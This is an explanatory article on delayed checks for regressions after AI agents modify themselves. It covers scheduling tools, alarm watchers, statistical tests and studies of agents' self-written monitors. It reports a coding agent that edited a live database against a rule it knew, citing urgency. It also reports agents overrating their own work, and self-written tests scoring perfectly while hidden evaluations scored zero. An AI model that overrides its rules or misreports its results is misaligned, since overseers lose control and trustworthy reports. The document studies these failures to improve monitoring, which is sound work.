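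The third method is a step in the deployment pipeline that keeps the release open until the check passes. AWS's bake time works this way. If the check crashes, the change doesn't spread further, as long as the pipeline treats a missing answer as a failure. Anthropic suggests a weaker version for its cloud tasks. The pipeline calls a task after each deployment, and the task posts "go" or "no-go" in the team's chat. The task starts as soon as it is called, so to check six hours after a deployment, the pipeline has to wait six hours before calling it. The pipeline must also wait for the answer, because a chat message alone doesn't stop the release.

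The call can include the version number and other details, but Claude Code labels that text as untrusted data. The agent will act on the text only if the task's saved prompt explicitly refers to it.

| Method | Original conversation | After a restart | Missed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code timer in a session | Kept | Returns when the user resumes the session, with exceptions | Lost |
| Claude Code desktop task | New session | Continues when the app is open | One catch-up run |
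| Claude Code cloud task | Usually a new session | Does not depend on the user's computer | Skipped if GitHub access lapses |
| Codex thread automation | Kept | Not documented; OpenAI advises keeping the app running | Not documented |
| Codex standalone automation | New run | Not documented; project automations need the app running | Not documented |
| Pipeline step | Only what the pipeline stores | Depends on the pipeline | Release stays open if no answer counts as failure |

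For the retry rule, a job on a separate server or in the cloud is the best choice. The agent's session may end within 24 hours, and a pipeline step that waited that long would hold up other changes. The job won't have the agent's conversation, but the record contains everything the check needs. A timer in the session is good enough for a first check after half an hour.

### How the set-up fails

The change itself can break the check. Suppose the agent's new rule also makes its log say "retries exhausted" instead of "failed". A check that counts the word "failed" will then report no failures, even if requests are failing. To guard against this, the check can count all requests as well as failures, and can send one request to an address that never answers to confirm that the failure is counted. A change that fills the server's disk may stop every scheduled job on it, which is a reason to run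 the check from another machine.

A second change can also ship during the observation window. If at 15:00 on Tuesday the agent edits its rule for combining orders, and tasks are slower on Wednesday, either edit could be the cause. The simplest precaution is to block further edits to the agent's rules until the check has run. If that would hold up edits for too long, the check should at least list every version that ran during the window.

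The check may examine the wrong version. Claude Code's desktop tasks normally work on the project folder as it stands, including unfinished edits, while cloud tasks normally take the latest code from the main branch. The check should therefore start by comparing the version it is running on with the one in the record.

Failures that produce no message often last longest. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app for concertgoers, built with AI coding agents. Every 60 seconds, a background program looks for concerts whose start time has passed and changes their status from "scheduled" to "live". This opens the chat and sends notifications to people who said they would attend.

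On 26 March 2026, five days after the feature's launch, the program broke because one earlier change had made the database return times as text and another expected a different format. The program kept running every minute, but it got no results and did nothing. For 48 hours no concert went live, and nobody noticed because the feature had no monitoring, alert or test. A delayed check that looked only for crashes and error messages would also have missed the failure.

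The feature failed again on 2 April, during a concert. The coding agent changed that concert's status by hand in the live database, although it knew a rule against doing so. When Meiklejohn asked why, the agent said it had put urgency first. Bob may not have faced any such pressure to break its rules during its 48 hours. The manual change also removed the only case that could have shown whether the new code worked. People or agents who repair individual cases by hand should record which ones, so that the check doesn't count them as successes.

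### A signal that must arrive

The remedy is for every check to send a message when it finishes, even if it found nothing wrong. A separate program, the watcher, raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive by a deadline. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

If the purchasing agent first uses its new retry rule at 10:15 on Tuesday, the second check is due at 10:15 on Wednesday. The watcher, on another machine, phones the engineer on duty if no message has arrived by 11:00. The margin has to cover normal lateness, because Anthropic warns that recurring timers in a Claude Code session can run up to 30 minutes late. The team should set up the watcher before the new rule takes effect, so that the alarm still goes off if the change breaks the agent immediately.

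Codex's default behaviour is less safe for delayed checks. It puts findings in an inbox and archives runs with no findings. This keeps the inbox short, but someone who reads only the inbox can't tell a check that passed from one that never ran. The prompt should require a report from every run.

A message confirming only that the program is running is not enough either, because Meiklejohn's program could have sent one every minute of the 48 hours. The message has to include evidence of the work, such as the number of concerts due that day and the number that went live. The number due must come from a separate count. The program skipped any concert that lacked either map coordinates or a start time, and a check that reused its search would have skipped the same ones. By 2 April, 204 of the app's 684 scheduled concerts had no coordinates and 176 had no start time. Comparing a count of the concerts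 dated 26 March with the number that went live could have revealed the problem that evening. On a day without concerts, the message would still arrive, with both numbers at zero.

The watcher can break as well. Once a month, the team can withhold a message on purpose and see whether the phone rings.

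## Deciding whether a difference is a regression

After any change, some figures will be slightly worse than the baseline by chance. The check has to separate these from real regressions. It can raise a *false alarm* when nothing has regressed, or it can *miss* a real regression. With the same amount of evidence, reducing false alarms increases misses. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts statistical tests to AI agents, sets a permitted rate for each kind of error.

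### LangChain's self-healing pipeline

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, runs an automatic check after every deployment of its GTM Agent (GTM is short for "go to market", the business of selling a product). In *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, Suresh (2026) describes a script that collects the logs from the build and the running server. If the build failed, the script sends the error and the latest diff straight to Open SWE, LangChain's coding agent, because the most recent change nearly always caused the failure.

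Errors on the running server are harder to judge because timeouts and outages at other companies happen all the time. The pipeline uses all errors from the previous seven days as its baseline. It replaces identifiers, timestamps and long numbers in each message and keeps the first 200 characters, so "order 4821973 timed out at 10:42" and "order 4822016 timed out at 10:51" count as the same error. It then collects the new version's errors for 60 minutes and groups them the same way. For each group, it calculates the number of errors expected in an hour and flags the group if a Poisson test gives a p-value below 0.05. It also flags any group that was not in the baseline if it occurs repeatedly within the hour.

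A flagged error goes to a triage agent, which first sorts the changed files into types such as program code, prompts, tests and documentation. If the change touched only files that don't run in production, it is very unlikely to have caused the error. Otherwise the agent must connect the error to a specific line of the diff. Suresh added this step because Open SWE tends to change code whenever it receives an error. If the triage agent finds a connection, Open SWE writes a fix and opens a pull request for a person to review, while the broken version stays live.

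Suresh has found the pipeline most useful for faults that don't cause obvious crashes, such as wrong default values and settings that differ between the code and the deployment. The post is a good guide to building such a check, but it doesn't report how many alarms, false alarms or misses there were, so it isn't evidence of the check's accuracy. The triage agent compares the current version only with the previous one, so it won't trace a bug introduced three deployments ago. The grouping can also mislead, because a common error will look new if a change rewords its message.

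### The Poisson test in numbers

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of events in a fixed time, if the events are independent and their average rate is known. With an average of λ events, the probability of exactly *k* is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing has changed. Suppose a service normally logs 2 timeouts an hour and logs 5 in the hour after a deployment. The probability of 5 or more is 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3), or about 0.053, which is just above LangChain's limit, so the pipeline would not flag it. If the service keeps logging 5 an hour, after four hours it will have logged 20 instead of the usual 8, and the p-value will be about 0.0003.

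The table assumes that the change really has raised the rate from 2 to 5 an hour.

| Window | Expected without a regression | Average with the regression | p-value of that average | Count needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 | 0.053 | 6 | 38% | 3 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 10 | 0.008 | 9 | 67% | 6 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 20 | 0.0003 | 14 | 93% | 12 |

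The one-hour check misses this regression more than half the time. The four-hour check nearly always finds it, but by then users have encountered four times as many extra errors. Severe regressions can be detected sooner. For example, if the baseline predicts a third of a timeout on average in the first ten minutes, seeing three gives a p-value of 0.005.

The probability that a change is at fault depends on how often changes cause regressions as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.03 does not make it 97 percent. If 20 of 1,000 deployments raise the timeout rate to 5 an hour, the four-hour check will catch about 19 of them. It will also go off after about 33 of the 980 harmless ones, because a normal four-hour window has 14 or more timeouts 3.4 percent of the time. Almost two in three alarms would be false, which is a good reason for a triage step.

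An engineer can also use the distribution to test a limit before the change ships. The record for the purchasing agent's retry rule specified an alarm at more than 60 lasting failures in a day, against a baseline of 40. If nothing has changed, the count will exceed that limit by chance about once in 800 days. But if the new rule raises the average to 60, the alarm will go off on slightly less than half of days. The average has to reach about 75, nearly double the baseline, for a single day's check to detect the increase 95 percent of the time. A team that wants to detect smaller increases as reliably needs a lower limit or several days of data.

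### What a clean result proves

If a fault affects a share *p* of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The shop's delayed check compares 200 prices with the database. If all 200 match, up to 1.5 percent of prices could still be wrong. Bob, an agent, found no rule violations in 44 commits, so its true violation rate could still be as high as about 7 percent (3 in 44), half the earlier rate that Bob assumed. Even this limit may be too low, because the commits came from only about ten working sessions, and commits from one session are hardly independent. With ten independent sessions and no violations, up to 26 percent of sessions could still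 contain one.

The same formula gives the number of cases needed to see a rare fault. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 orders for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 500 orders an hour, that takes 60 hours. A clean check after six hours, with 3,000 orders, would have had only a 26 percent chance of catching the fault.

### Finding a small loss of quality

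Many regressions make a system fail slightly more often at tasks it already sometimes failed. If the success rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of tasks needed for each version is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 applies to a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, counting changes in either direction, and has a *power* of 80 percent, meaning it detects a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time.

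Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent takes about 350 tasks per version. Detecting a fall from 70 to 67 percent takes about 3,800, and one from 70 to 69 percent about 33,000. The 3% drop that led Anthropic to withdraw its prompt change is similar to the second case, so a few dozen test tasks would probably have missed it. *AgentAssay* puts the price of one agent trial at $0.01 to $1.00, so 3,800 trials of each version would cost between $76 and $7,600.

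Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. Suppose that on 6 percent of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on 3 percent only the new one does. The success rate again falls by three points, but about 780 tasks are enough to detect it. The result depends only on the roughly 70 tasks where the two versions differ. Pairing the runs in this way helps less if the agent's results vary when it repeats the same task.

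Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a check for model updates on this fact. The old and new models both process the same live inputs, though only one has to serve users. Where their answers agree, the update can't have changed how many are correct. So if they disagree on 1 percent of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, even if nobody knows the correct answers. If they disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements. In replays of 785 pairs of models, the method cleared 56 percent of harmless updates without any labels. When it did need labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. The method works for outputs such as categories, where two answers are plainly the same or different. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to grade, which is most of what a support assistant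 produces.

"No regression" means that any fall is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. Every check needs a tolerance because no amount of data can prove that two versions are exactly equal. A check may also end without enough evidence either way. For example, a p-value of 0.3 from 50 tasks is compatible with both no change and a fall of ten points. The team should record that result as "undecided", just as it records "not tested" for a fault that had no chance to appear.

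### Daily cycles, bursts and changed traffic

LangChain's baseline is an average over a whole week, but few services have the same error rate at all hours. A service might log 4 errors an hour during eight busy hours and 1 an hour for the rest of the day. The average is 2, so the one-hour check raises an alarm at 6 errors. Without any regression, this would cause false alarms in 21 percent of busy hours. The same limit is too high for quiet hours. If a change made errors two and a half times as frequent, the check would detect it in only 4 percent of those hours.

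A simple remedy is to compare matched hours, such as 10:00 to 11:00 on Tuesday with the same hour on earlier Tuesdays, but this leaves less data in the baseline. If the only comparison is one earlier hour with 2 errors, then 5 errors after the change are weak evidence of a regression. If seven errors were spread at random over two equal hours, at least five would fall in the second hour 23 percent of the time. The earlier p-value of 0.053 is correct only if the rate of 2 an hour is known exactly. Several weeks of matched hours give a more precise estimate of that rate, provided that the system ran comparable versions in those weeks.

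Errors also come in bursts. When a supplier's server is down for a minute, every request in that minute fails for the same reason, but a Poisson test counts each failure as separate evidence. Suresh acknowledges this and relies on the triage agent to recognise such cases. The team can also check the baseline for bursts. If errors followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 2 an hour, about 3 of the week's 168 hours would contain 6 or more. If the logs contain 15 such hours, the alarm will go off in about 9 percent of normal hours, and the team should raise the limit until few baseline hours exceed it.

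A change can also create bursts. Under the purchasing agent's old rule, a request that never succeeded produced two errors, one for the first attempt and one for the retry. Under the new rule, it produces five. The error count could more than double while the supplier's server behaves exactly as before. Counting failed orders instead of log lines avoids this.

A change in traffic can look like a loss of quality. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools and refusal policies among the things that can change while a language model is in use. Suppose a support assistant resolves 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones. If half the questions are easy, it resolves 70 percent overall. If a new product then reduces the share of easy questions to 42.5 percent, the overall figure drops to 67 percent, although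 the assistant answers each type of question as well as before. Comparing results separately for easy and hard questions would show no change, but that requires sorting the questions by difficulty.

Running the old version at the same time deals with all these problems better than any adjustment to the baseline, since the same hours, outages and customers then affect both versions. The shop could leave one of its ten servers on the old version until the delayed check has run. If the change made no difference, that server should produce about a tenth of the errors, whatever the time of day. For a change to an agent's rules, the system can keep both sets and choose one at random for each new task. Neither method works if the versions affect each other, for example if the new one writes bad data to a database that both of them read. Keeping a server on the old version also delays any benefit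 of the change for a tenth of customers. A team that deploys many times a day may have to reserve this method for its riskiest changes.

### Graders that make mistakes

When no simple rule defines success, a language model often grades the answers. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of good answers but also 20 percent of bad ones. If the true success rate falls from 70 to 67 percent, the measured rate falls from 69 to 66.9 percent. The grader's mistakes shrink the difference from 3 points to 2.1, so the check needs about 7,700 tasks per version to detect it instead of 3,800.

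A biased grader is worse than one that makes random errors, because more data won't correct the bias. A grader that gives longer answers higher scores will show an improvement when a prompt change makes the assistant wordier. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) warn in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that a grader can overstate an update's gain if it shares the biases of the signal used to develop the update.

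They correct the grader with a limited number of human labels. In the simplest form of this correction, the grader might estimate from 3,000 questions that the new version is 2 points better. People then label 300 of those questions, chosen at random, and find that the grader overestimated the gain by 4 points on average. The corrected estimate is a loss of 2 points. It also uses the grader's scores on the 2,700 unlabelled questions, so it can be more precise than an estimate based on the 300 labels alone.

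Zhou and colleagues also ask which questions people should label. Choosing those on which the grader is unsure can be very inefficient. If the grader assigns a 99 percent probability that only the new version answered correctly, the truth could still be that only the old one did. Such questions are rarely labeled, so each label must stand for many others, and the test has to be conservative in case one of them favors the old version. Their method therefore gives each question a chance of being labeled that is at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the grader's prediction.

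In simulations with 3,000 questions, the method needed between 23 and 1,535 labels to decide whether an update had improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within the tolerance. Random labelling without a grader needed 2.45 times as many on average, Balachandran's method 2.88 times and the design that concentrates on uncertain questions 6.49 times. Random labelling that used the grader's predictions needed only 1.16 times as many, so a small team could reasonably start with that simpler design.

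### Many tests at once

A test at the 5 percent significance level can raise a false alarm in one case out of 20 when nothing is wrong. If a team makes 50 harmless deployments and tests 20 metrics after each one, it runs 1,000 tests and should expect about 50 false alarms. If the metrics are independent, about 64 percent of the deployments will have at least one false alarm.

LangChain's pipeline runs a separate test for each group of errors, and rare errors make the problem worse. If an error occurred 8 times in the past week, the expected number for the next hour is 0.048, and a single occurrence gives a p-value of 0.047. A Poisson test with a limit of 0.05 therefore flags every error that occurred at most 8 times in the past week and then once in the hour after the deployment. A service with 100 kinds of error, each occurring 8 times a week, would average nearly five flags in an ordinary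 hour. Requiring at least two or three occurrences, as the pipeline does for errors it has never seen before, would remove most of these flags.

The financial software company Ramp had the same problem on a larger scale with Ramp Sheets, its spreadsheet product. Whenever engineers merge a change, an agent reads the diff and writes monitors for the new code. Within a few weeks, Ramp went from ten monitors to more than a thousand, one for every 75 lines of code. In their first week, the monitors caught 40 bugs, each within minutes of a user running into it. But ordinary user activity also set off many alerts, most of them false. If a thousand monitors each check a new five-minute window and give a false alarm only once in 10,000 windows, there will still be about 29 false alarms a day.

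Ramp added a triage agent that fixes the problem a monitor flags if it is real, and otherwise adjusts or deletes the monitor. This reduces noise but can silence a monitor that caught a real regression, so in a delayed check any new limit should apply only to data collected after the limit is set.

The standard correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each gets a limit of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, and the chance of any false alarm after one deployment is at most 5 percent. Over 50 deployments, the team should expect at most 2.5 false alarms instead of 50.

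The correction makes checks miss more regressions. In the Poisson example, the one-hour check would need 8 errors instead of 6 to raise an alarm, and its chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 5 errors an hour would drop from 38 to 13 percent. The four-hour check would need 18 errors and would still detect the rise 70 percent of the time. Choosing the two or three most important metrics and recording them in advance is therefore better than testing 20 and correcting for all of them. The others can still help diagnose the problem after an alarm.

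Another option is to repeat a suspicious test on new data before raising an alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that two independent tests both give one is 0.25 percent. If each test catches a real regression 93 percent of the time, both tests will catch it about 86 percent of the time, but the faulty version runs for twice as long before the alarm.

Correcting across deployments is harder because nobody knows how many there will be. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes dividing one total error rate among successive releases in advance. A team could allow the first release 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent and so on, and the total would never exceed 5 percent, but by the tenth release the limit would be about 0.005 percent. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) objects to such schemes for agents that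 modify themselves indefinitely, because the allowed error rate shrinks so quickly that real differences go unnoticed. Most teams would do better to limit the false alarms per deployment and accept that a few will occur each month.

### Looking before the planned time

If a team plans a check for 16:00 but also looks at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, ready to act as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. Miller (2015), in *Simple Sequential A/B Testing*, says it is usually a bad idea to stop a comparison early because its result has become significant. Acting early is understandably tempting, since every hour of waiting prolongs the harm if the change is bad.

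*Sequential tests* solve this problem. They keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often someone looks. Miller's simple procedure fixes a sample size at the start, splits users equally between the versions and counts the results as they arrive. For errors, one could count up to 100 in total and raise an alarm if the new version ever has 20 more than the old one. If the versions are equally good, each error is equally likely to come from either, and the chance of a false alarm is just under 5 percent. If the new version makes twice as many errors as the old one, the alarm will typically come after about 60 errors in total.

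The rule in *PACE* works like a series of bets. ZayxShawn runs an agent with its old and new prompts on the same tasks and ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time only the new prompt succeeds and by 0.5 each time only the old one does. If the new prompt is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The agent adopts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight tasks on which only the new prompt succeeds. To look for a regression, an engineer can swap the two multipliers and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

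In experiments with small language models where no real improvement was possible, agents that kept any prompt with a higher score on 40 test tasks adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of those changes, 72 to 100 percent did not help on new tasks. Agents that used the sequential test adopted almost no changes. But the 5 percent limit applies to each proposed change, so an agent that tries hundreds may still adopt a few useless ones.

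### Netflix's sequential canary tests

Netflix uses sequential tests to compare new versions of its apps with old ones. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain that the company's earlier canary system used tests meant to be run only once, but developers ran them repeatedly to find regressions early.

The new system randomly assigns users to the new or old version. One of its metrics is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of delays instead of the average, because a change could lengthen the longest delays without affecting the average. The longest delays matter most because people with slow connections are already close to losing patience.

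For each version, the system plots a curve showing the share of delays below each length, with a band around it to show the uncertainty. The bands narrow as data arrive, but they stay wide enough that both contain their true curves at every moment of the test, with a probability the developer chooses. The system raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. If the bands become narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than the developer's tolerance, the test ends and the new version passes. For events such as errors, the system applies the same method to the times between consecutive events.

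In one canary test, the system detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, with false alarms limited to 1 percent. After 100 seconds of data, it estimated that the median delay had grown by 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another test, a bug prevented videos from starting on several kinds of device, and the system detected the missing starts after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two selected cases, and the paper does not report how many alarms in normal use were false.

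Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of data streams with no difference between them and ran each test after every new pair of values, up to 5,000 pairs. Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, two common tests designed for a single look at the data, each had a nominal false-alarm limit of 5 percent. They raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs, respectively, while the sequential test raised none.

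This protection requires more data. By the paper's formulas, after 1,000 observations a 95 percent band for a single look extends about 4.3 percentage points above and below the curve. The sequential band extends about 8.7 points and needs roughly 4,000 observations to narrow to 4.3. Netflix collects that many within seconds or minutes, but the shop's purchasing agent sends only 2,000 requests a day.

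The method for counting events also assumes that they arrive at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a one-minute test but not for one that runs from morning to night. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests would probably violate the assumption, though they note that daily patterns affect both versions equally. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests that remain valid when rates vary over time. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* covers support calls and crashes, which a team may want to watch for days. Both methods need the old version to keep running, or at least some users who have not received the change.

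A delayed check that runs once at its planned time needs no sequential test. With checks at 6 and 24 hours, as in the purchasing agent's record, the team can use an ordinary test with a limit of 2.5 percent each time. A team that wants to look every few minutes should use a sequential test. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise readers to consider whether the data arrive in batches or as a continuous stream. A team can also combine the two approaches, using a sequential test to watch for severe failures from the first minute and the planned check to look for smaller ones in the full 24 hours of data.

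## Whether a system can check its own changes

A sound statistical test doesn't help if the check counts the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent writes its new retry rule on the false assumption that the supplier discards every repeated order, however late it arrives. The rule sends some orders twice. Because of the same assumption, the agent's delayed check counts orders that never got through but not duplicates. The next day, the check shows that lasting failures have fallen from 40 to 5. The agent reports a success even though the shop is paying for goods it didn't want, because the same mistake affected the change, the check and the judgement.

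### Tests that repeat the mistake in the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests that language models wrote with and without seeing the faulty code. The study collected faulty programs that five models had written for small programming tasks, then had the models write tests for them, either in the conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the description alone.

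The models that had seen the code had also seen the description, so they did not lack information. In a related experiment, adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step produced more tests but did not close the gap. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had left out the easiest ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models given buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84 percent of all tests) than exposed it (2.98 percent).

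Agents are also too generous when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second agent running the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 percent, but the true success rate was 35 percent. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so a check that uses measurements from the live system has better evidence.

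### Programs that fail without raising an alarm

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether agents write checks that detect when their own programs stop working. The agents wrote programs that ran without a language model, and improved them by running them and studying the failures. The process kept a new version only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded an agent for writing good checks.

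The study covered five domains:

- *Seaquest*, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers
- *Kangaroo*, another arcade game
- *Craftax*, a survival game
- service autoscaling, in which the program adds and removes servers to keep a simulated service within its targets
- AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report.

Up to seven models wrote the programs in each domain. The main results come from Codex, and parts of the study were repeated with Claude Code and five open models.

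Some program formats required the agent to write down what each rule relied on, such as what an action costs or achieves, and to add a check that ran at every step. Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment. In one AppWorld change, the payment app listed only sent payments by default, instead of both sent and received payments. Separate AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes. The study used only changes that left the task possible.

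Each program ran ten times under each change. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original task performance, and a check counted as missing that failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten runs.

The study compared the programs' own checks with two simple outside detectors. The first, the outcome rule, raised an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescued divers, fell below half the program's normal average. The second, the general monitor, learned the usual range of many recorded figures from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a figure left its range. The table gives the results for Codex's programs. An alarm is needless if the program still worked after the change.

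| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Needless alarms: own checks / outcome rule / general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% / 11% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% / 0% / 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% / 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Outcome not visible | 61% | 0% / – / 40% |
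| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% / 7% / 100% |

The outcome rule did far better than the agents' own checks in three domains. It had an advantage because it almost repeats the study's definition of a failure. It would also usually miss a program that lost a third of its performance. But any of the agents could have written such a rule, and under the standard instructions they mostly checked mechanisms rather than outcomes.

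The general monitor raised an alarm for most changes in the first three domains, whether or not they were harmful. A team that called an engineer for every alarm would often be calling about a harmless change. In Craftax the monitor was useless, because it also raised an alarm on 68 percent of days with no change.

The miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. For Codex's checks in Seaquest, the 95 percent interval runs from 32 to 71 percent. AppWorld is the only domain where the miss rate, pooled across all models, is clearly above half. Craftax, the one domain where Codex's checks caught every failure, had only eight failures from three programs.

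### A check whose condition never arises

One Codex program for Seaquest normally rescued 3.6 divers per game. It had a rule for chasing any diver in sight, and the rule's check tested whether touching a diver raised the number on board by one. Then a change to the game made divers swim away whenever the submarine came close. The submarine chased them but never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. The program rescued no divers in ten games, and none of its checks raised an alarm.

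The check was correct, but it tested only what happens after contact, and the change had prevented contact. In the shop, a check that every order sent to the supplier arrives exactly once would also pass if the agent stopped sending orders. The minimum of 20 retried requests in the retry rule's record protects against this.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. Codex's checks for Seaquest sometimes recorded violations in normal play too, and no limit on the number of violations separated failing programs from healthy ones. It worked better to also count how often each check passed. When Cao and colleagues learned the normal range of violations from 20 ordinary games and raised an alarm outside it, they still missed 61 percent of the failures. Adding the normal range of passed checks reduced this to 15 percent, with false alarms in about 4 percent of unchanged games. They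 had chosen these settings on the same data. On 16 new Codex programs for Seaquest, the rule missed only 11 percent of the failures, but it raised false alarms for a third of the harmless changes.

### Telling the author what the check is for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not tell the agent that its program would run unattended or that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying so for 16 new Codex sessions. It also explained that the game might change without notice, that only an alarm could bring the agent back to repair the program, and that a false alarm would call the agent back unnecessarily.

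Codex's checks then missed 6 percent of the failures, compared with 69 percent for 16 programs written under the standard instructions. All 16 informed programs, and none of the others, checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Without these progress checks, the informed programs would have missed 70 percent, so their checks on mechanisms were no better than before. However, alarms in unchanged games rose from 6 to 10 percent.

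In AppWorld, misses fell from 95 percent to zero. The programs had no way to check whether the finished report was correct, so Codex obtained the same information in different ways and compared the results. For example, it requested a filtered list, then filtered the full list itself and checked that the two matched. The resulting programs were about three times as long as the standard ones and produced a correct report on 96 percent of unchanged days, compared with 100 percent for the standard ones.

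Codex did not leave many failures undetected once it was told the purpose, although Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that it would. But the same paragraph of instructions did little for three open models in AppWorld, which still missed 84, 87 and 100 percent of their failures. A team that uses another model can't assume that clear instructions will be enough.

Asking for more checks can also cause more false alarms. When Codex was instructed to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of unchanged Seaquest games. Adding an instruction to first test the monitors on normal games made almost no difference. Every monitor passed Codex's final test, usually on six recordings, but then raised an alarm in at least 90 percent of the unchanged games used for evaluation.

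### What a late or missing call costs

Cao and colleagues combined recorded results into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. Whatever raised the alarm could call the agent once, and the repaired program took over the next day. Each deployment's score was its output as a share of the output from ten normal days. A program that stops working completely on day 4 and never recovers scores 0.30.

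| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Perfectly timed call on day 4 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Better repairs would barely have helped the programs that relied on their own checks. A perfect repairer would have raised the score by only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling, because in many deployments the programs did not call it in time. False alarms also lowered the score. In 24 of the 61 failing Seaquest deployments, the checks used up the only repair call before anything had changed. If early calls had not counted against the limit, the score would have been 0.60 instead of 0.46.

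In Seaquest, waiting one, two or three days after the general monitor's alarm lowered the score by 0.05, 0.14 and 0.21 respectively, the last of which equals about two days of normal work. In AppWorld, the standard checks scored 0.36, hardly better than the 0.33 scored without any call. The informed checks scored 0.90, the same as a call on the day of the change.

The replays also included a call fixed in advance for day 5, which resembles a delayed check that always leads to a repair session. It scored 0.77 in Seaquest and 0.75 in autoscaling when the change came before day 4. When the change came before day 6, the call was too early and the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54. A team rarely knows when its environment will change, but it knows when an agent deploys a new version, so it can schedule the check for after the deployment.

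### When the program changes instead of the environment

The programs in these tests stayed the same while their surroundings changed, whereas self-modification usually changes the program and leaves its surroundings the same. The study therefore tests self-written checks rather than regressions caused by self-modification, and its miss rates don't apply directly to those regressions. An agent that edits its own rule knows roughly what the edit affects, so it could write a better check than an agent that has to anticipate any change. But a mistake in the edit can reappear in the check, as it did in the shop.

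*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to self-modification. Over ten rounds, language models rewrote both a program that played an Atari game and the tests that judged it, while a hidden evaluation measured how well the program played. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games. In the hidden evaluation, its Seaquest program scored zero, compared with 68 for random play, and its Pong program lost 21 to 0. These scores show that the self-written tests measured the wrong thing, but not that the programs had got worse, because they were weak to begin with.

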